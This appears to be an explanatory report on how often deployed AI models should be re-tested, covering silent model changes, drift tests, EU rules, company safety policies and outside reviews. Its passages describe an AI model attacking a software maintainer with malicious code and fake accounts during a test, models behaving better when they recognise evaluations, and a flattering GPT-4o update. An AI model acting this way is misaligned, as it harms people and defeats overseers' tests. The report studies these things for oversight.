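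xAI also had trouble with instructions in 2025. On three occasions, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT and its critics

Users suspected that language models were getting worse well before these incidents. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and found large differences on several tasks. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 98% to about 2%.

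The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. Every number in that draft's test was prime, so a model that could not test whether a number was prime would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". The June version also tended to put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues counted such code as unable to run directly and did not check whether it was otherwise correct.

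The critics were right about ability, but a change in behaviour can still do damage. The new formatting, for example, would break software that passes GPT-4's code straight to another program. A constancy test should therefore flag changes in both ability and behaviour, and someone then has to use a balanced test to find out whether the model has become worse.

The comparison also needs a measure of ordinary variation, because language models often answer the same question differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Chen and colleagues did something close to this, and found that the same version gave different answers in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases. If the difference between two months were smaller than that, it would be poor evidence of drift.

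### Hourly checks for silent changes

OpenAI had openly released the March and June models as different versions, so the 2023 comparison could not show whether suppliers change models silently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for silent changes by monitoring 189 hosted models from ten suppliers every hour. The monitoring lasted more than four months, but covered most models for only part of that time.

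Their test costs almost nothing. It sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a probability, and some suppliers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hours and compared the result with the next 24 hours:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

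Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If S jumped far above its usual level for that model, they recorded a suspected change.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. Thirty-four affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the test cannot show whether a change made the answers worse.

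None of the 37 changes was in an OpenAI model. At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 models would have had about six changes while the researchers watched them, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's models were probably more stable than average, though the calculation is less reliable because a single company's models may change together.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in models that don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the models the team could reach through one large gateway return them. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives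 the same token every time.

The researchers tried five such prompts three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times for a quarter of prompts, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model does this on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The supplier of one of the eight confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

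### Pinned versions that still changed

Version pinning means asking for a fixed version of a model by its exact name, so that the supplier will not replace it with a newer one. It protects against new weights, but it is doubtful that it also protects against changes in the serving software.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind this model's name, though changes to the serving software may cause "minor differences". The measured effect of option order on the model's answers roughly halved between the two months. The measured effect of whether the question asked about approving or opposing stayed the same to three decimal places. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned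 in 59% of trials in June and in none in August.

The measure that halved is based on only 11 groups of matched questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The disappearance of reasoning is much harder to dismiss. Huang found no notice of a change and could not identify its cause.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 showed a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly none in eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the test software could produce eight results of exactly zero. Nobody has confirmed an update. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

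Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" is supposed to follow whatever ChatGPT users receive. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it twice, two months apart, in long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The model's behaviour reversed between the two tests.

They also compared the API with the chat window, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. But a constancy test through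 the API clearly cannot replace one in the product that people use.

### One worn pump and one model for everyone

When a pump's battery wears out, the patient connected to it is at risk, but a nurse can fetch another pump, which will probably work. A fault in a model's new weights reaches every user of the model at once. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the flattering update.

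Suppose 200 hospitals each have one pump, and each pump has an independent 1% chance of being faulty on a given day. On average two hospitals have a faulty pump, and the chance that more than ten do is below one in 100,000. Now suppose all 200 rely on the same language model, which also has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day. The average is still two hospitals, but the fault affects all 200 at once, on average one day in 100. A second copy of the model would have the same fault, so the hospitals' backup has to be the previous version, a different model or a way to work without one.

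Shared faults also have an advantage, because one tester can find the fault for everyone and the supplier can repair every copy at once. OpenAI replaced its update worldwide in about a day, whereas a manufacturer with a bad batch of batteries has to reach every affected pump.

Some faults fall between these extremes. At the peak of Anthropic's routing fault, 84% of requests to Sonnet 4 still went to the right servers, so one customer could have serious problems while another saw nothing wrong. Pumps that run the same software can also share a fault.

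### Three simple checks applied to the incidents

A hospital or company that depends on a hosted model could keep a register entry for it, pin its version and run a daily constancy test of perhaps 100 questions. The table gives estimates of how much each measure would have helped.

| Incident | Register entry | Pinned version | 100 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Helps only if the supplier announces the change | Protects API customers, but not people using ChatGPT | Catches it only if some questions test for flattery |
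| Misrouted requests | Shows which platform each team uses | No help | Very unlikely at 0.8%, uncertain at 16% |
| Stray characters | Shows which platform each team uses | No help | May catch it, if a program searches for them |
| Wrong next tokens | Shows which platform each team uses | No help | Unreliable, because the fault came and went |
| Lower reasoning effort | Catches it if staff record the setting and recheck it | Helps only if the setting is fixed too | May catch it, if run in Claude Code |
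| Deleted reasoning | Helps to date the fault | An older Claude Code release would probably avoid it | Misses it, unless a test session sits idle for an hour |
| Word limit | Helps to date the fault | An older Claude Code release would probably avoid it | Probably misses a 3% drop |

A register entry can shorten the search for a fault, though it cannot detect one by itself. For a hosted model, it should record the platform, interface, system prompt and reasoning setting as well as the model's name. With these details, a company that used Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon in August 2025 could have seen that only the staff on one service were complaining, and moved them to the other.

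OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its release notes also gave too little detail. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and state their known limitations. Without such notices, users have no update to record in a register and nothing to prompt a new test.

A customer who pins an old version also keeps its faults. Someone who stayed on an older release of Claude Code to avoid the word limit might have kept the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

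The small test's main weakness is its size. If the 3% drop meant a fall from 80% of questions correct to 77%, detecting it would take about 1,400 questions, or two weeks at 100 a day, but the faulty prompt was live for four days. Using the same questions each time and comparing the answers to each one reduces the number needed, because some questions are always harder than others. For the GPT-4o update, a daily test for flattery would have found the problem at most two days before users complained. OpenAI would have gained far more by running that test before release, and it has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

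The test should also report each kind of behaviour separately. Averaging Huang's two measures would have made the drift look smaller, and Kaplan found that an overall score missed drift concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

Kaplan's experiments are a reason to vary the settings in re-tests as well. He trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would accept being shut down. One model could reason before answering. Its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on they looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan caused this drift on purpose in small models, so large commercial ones may behave differently. But when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's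 default effort, it moved many users to a setting that a test at the old default would not have covered.

If the questions are public, they may end up in a later model's training data, which can raise its score even if the model is no more capable. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends adding new questions alongside the fixed ones.

Frequent broad testing can become expensive for volunteers. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that ran a standard set of tests on five hosted models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own one-token test would cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They suggest running the cheap test constantly and starting a fuller investigation when it flags a possible change, which is a form of event-triggered re-evaluation. This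 would suit an unannounced change to a model's weights, but it would not have caught the Claude Code faults, because a single letter sent to the API never passes through Claude Code.

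## Timetables for re-evaluating the most capable AI models

A company that re-tests a hosted model usually wants to know whether it has got worse. Developers of the most capable models also have to check whether a model has got better at something dangerous, such as designing biological weapons, breaking into computer networks or doing AI research with little human help. Unlike a hospital pump, a model might therefore fail an inspection because it has improved, for example at biology.

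The rules for repeating these tests can be based on dates, events or a measured quantity. That quantity is usually computing power, much as a hospital may track a battery's running hours.

### The European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Companies can meet the duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

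The Code's safety and security chapter requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company chooses the trigger points for these tests and justifies them in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining them by time, stage of development, user access, the computing power used in training or in answering, or the model's tools and permissions. It doesn't set any numbers for the lighter tests, so a company could test every month, each time training compute doubles, or before opening a model to a new group of users.

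A full risk assessment is due before a company releases a model in Europe. It is due again if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. The Code gives several examples of such grounds:

- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially.
- People use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways.
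- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests have appeared.

The company then updates its model report, which goes to the EU's AI Office. If the company itself is making the change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time".

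A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

The exception for unchanged models weakens the rule in cases where hospitals find scheduled tests most useful. If outsiders discover a new way around an unchanged model's safeguards, the Code treats the discovery as grounds for an update, but someone at the company has to notice it and judge it material. If nobody does, the six-month rule does not require an update, because the model itself has not changed.

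The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How three companies changed their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish their own safety policies. The early versions mostly timed re-evaluations by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

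Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold rule but allowed up to six months of improvements to accumulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this scheme with risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also includes risk reports.

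The table sorts the main rules, including those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, lighter tests | Points the company chooses | Any of the three |
| EU Code, full assessment | The case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Event-triggered |
| EU Code, updated report | Six months, with exceptions | Calendar-based |
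| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Metered and calendar-based |
| Anthropic, late 2024 to early 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Metered and calendar-based |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Three to six months | Calendar-based |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Metered and event-triggered |
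| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use a model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Event-triggered |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Metered and calendar-based |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Regularly", with early-warning limits | No fixed interval |

All three companies dropped their metered rules, which had the clear advantage of making tests more frequent when progress sped up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rule that requires testing after each fourfold increase triggers a test every 7.2 months. If progress doubles in speed, so that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the interval falls to 3.6 months, while a six-month rule would stay at six months. But effective compute is hard to measure, because somebody has to estimate how much each new training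 method adds to it.

Anthropic's current interval also applies to risk reports rather than tests. Under a hospital's maintenance schedule, a technician has to measure a pump's flow again. A company can base a new risk report partly on old results, so a new report does not necessarily mean that anyone has repeated a particular test.

### When an unchanged model becomes more capable

A better tube does not make a pump's motor stronger, but a model with fixed weights can do more when people give it better instructions, a web browser, a program that checks its work, or more time to think.

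Suppose a model can write code that breaks into a certain system in 5% of attempts. If someone connects it to software that tests each attempt and lets it try 50 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. The model's weights haven't changed, but a test that allowed only one attempt would have badly underestimated the danger.

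*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a range of such techniques. Most of them improved results on a relevant test by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some were worth more than twentyfold. Several techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights, but this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each gain applied to particular tasks, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together. The models in the review are now old, but the problem still applies to any model that people can connect to new tools.

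Developers can allow for these gains by setting an early-warning limit below the level that worries them:

warning limit = dangerous score − (expected gain per month × months until the next test)

If a score of 50% would be dangerous, better tools add 5 points a month, and the next test is six months away, the warning limit should be 20%. If the gain rises to 10 points a month, the formula gives −10%, so no score is low enough to justify waiting six months. Testing every three months would bring the limit back to 20%. Setting this limit is harder than setting one for a battery whose capacity the hospital has measured for years, because the expected gain is a guess about tools that don't exist yet.

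### A model that recognises the test

An infusion pump works the same way whether or not a technician is testing it. Some machines have behaved differently when tested, such as the Volkswagen diesel cars that engineers programmed to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only then. A language model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute reports that no harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested.

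The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better because they suspect a test. The attack rate alone can't show which. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attacks in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 30% of tests, the measured attack rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.3%. If a later version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, although this version is just as likely to attack when it thinks the situation is real.

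Another test in the Institute's replay complicates this explanation. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what it was told, or its belief may have had little effect on what it did. A model's remark that it is being tested is therefore only a rough guide to why it behaves well.

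Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Developers can make tests more realistic, but more realistic tests are more likely to affect real people if something goes wrong, as the July incident shows. They can also examine how models behave in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. That evidence is more useful for finding common faults than for finding behaviour that appears only in rare and dangerous situations.

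### Tests that leak or become too easy

A hospital can use the same flow test on its pumps for decades because the pumps do not learn from it. Suppose a language model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but 20% of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) rather than 60%.

A leaked test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes effort but is otherwise fairly harmless. A leaked test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests is worse, because the model may look safe by refusing the familiar questions but still answer new ones.

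Tests also saturate when models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. A low score on a test of automated research can be good evidence that a model is not dangerous in that way, but a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at or above the highest level the test can measure, much as a scale that stops at 100 kilograms cannot weigh a heavier patient. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated. The company still rated the risk low, but less confidently than before.

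Replacing an old test breaks the comparison with the baseline, unless someone also runs the old model on the new test. Often nobody outside the company could do this accurately. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or how random the model's answers were. It also found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. If a retest differed from such a baseline by a few points, the cause might be a change in the model or just a different setting.

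### What outside reviewers found

When AI models score close to the maximum on its tests, a company has to rely more on judgement, such as its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has checked several of Anthropic's judgements.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR based its own conclusion partly on tests and experience from after the model's release, which were not in the report.

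The August report raised a more consequential problem, which concerned Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could read, added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

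In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR also judged that the report understated the acceleration and, in Brinsa's account, suggested that describing it as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. The calculated 1.97 is below 2, but by much less than the uncertainty in such estimates. The more serious fault was that the public wording left out Anthropic's own doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold.

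METR then made its own estimate for October. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to the same post, Anthropic had written earlier that week in its S-1, the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had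 observed in current ones.

These reviews found errors that a reader of the public reports could not have found. They still fall short of a hospital inspection, in which a surveyor can pick a ventilator from the register and check it. METR had benchmark scores, internal training data and interviews with staff, but it neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

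The terms vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives managers less power to avoid a critical reviewer.

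### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a clear example of a hidden failure. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, and ordinary users have no reason to notice when a classifier is missing.

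*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems in use, separates four activities that people often lump together as "monitoring". This distinction helps explain what might have found the fault. The last column applies the four activities to the missing filter.

| Activity | What it can establish | Would it have found the missing filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Whether the evidence and the permission to operate are still current | Only if reviewers asked for evidence from every route to the model |
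| Continuous monitoring | Whether a measured signal has crossed a limit | Yes, if staff tracked the share of conversations the filter had checked on each route |
| Scheduled challenge | Whether safeguards still work when staff deliberately test them | Yes, if staff sent a forbidden request by the contractors' route |
| Event-triggered reassessment | Whether particular evidence still holds after a change | Only if someone treated the contractors' route as a new deployment |

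An acceptance test on the contractors' route in May 2025 should have found the fault on the first day. Failing that, a challenge every three months would have limited the gap to about three months. If the 133 million conversations were spread evenly over the period, the filter would then have covered about 97 million of them.

The number of attempts in a challenge also matters. If a filter blocks every one of n independent test requests, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is

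1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 29 successful blocks, a filter's failure rate could still be almost 10%. Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 successful blocks to bring that upper limit below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. One request is enough to find a filter that is switched off completely, but finding a rare weakness takes thousands of requests that resemble what a real attacker would send.

Srivastava also proposes that each piece of evidence should have an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A minor model update would require retesting anything that depends critically on the model, but only reviewing evidence to which the model is merely relevant. A major update would invalidate the critical evidence. Companies would then not have to repeat every test after every change, which few could afford.

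For the systems that need the closest attention, Srivastava suggests a default schedule of daily signal checks, weekly human reviews, monthly safeguard retests and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For the least critical, retests and human reviews are yearly. Srivastava did not derive these intervals from failure data, and the only worked example is an invented customer-service agent. Nobody has tested the paper's seven hypotheses about the method's benefits, which include that teams can afford to keep the records and that outside challenges find faults that self-assessment misses. The method also has no rule for adding up small changes, so many patches could slowly alter a system without requiring a retest.

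### Fixed intervals or triggers

The best argument for fixed intervals is that they don't depend on anyone noticing a trigger. Nothing visibly changed during the eleven months without a filter. Anthropic's routine evaluations also missed its server faults in 2025, and OpenAI underestimated the effects of an update that made its model flatter users. Developers also have an incentive to decide that a change is too small to justify an expensive assessment, and a fixed date leaves them less room to do so.

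Release dates are a poor substitute for a timetable because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's August report covers a model, called Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. A rule that called for tests only before public release would never apply to it, even if staff used it for months.

However, re-evaluating at fixed intervals takes a lot of staff time. The August report is 186 pages long, and the people best able to write it are probably those who could otherwise be improving the safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the drafting of the new policy writes that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. This is a first-hand account, but it comes from someone defending a decision to loosen the company's rules.

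A deadline can also lead developers to put punctuality ahead of quality. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, it gave the risk of rushed, lower-quality testing as a reason. It also admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety, whereas a punctual test with poor tools or leaked questions could miss a real danger. An inspector who checked only the dates would fault the late test and pass the flawed one.

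The pace of change is a harder problem. The August report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. If the next report follows six months later, the newest published evidence will be seven months old just before its release. At twice the earlier speed, seven months of progress equals 14 months at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in around six weeks. Published estimates can therefore go out of date quickly, although part of this rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it isn't evidence that progress itself accelerated that much.

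Shorter intervals would help, but producing a 186-page report every month would be impractical. A company could run quick tests of its safeguards every month, test dangerous capabilities after a set rise in measured performance, and produce the long report every six months. Srivastava proposes that evidence expire on a set date or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. Anthropic's policies before 2026 similarly limited both the increase in effective compute and the time between tests. The compute limit brought the next test forward when progress was fast, and the time limit covered changes that the compute estimate missed.
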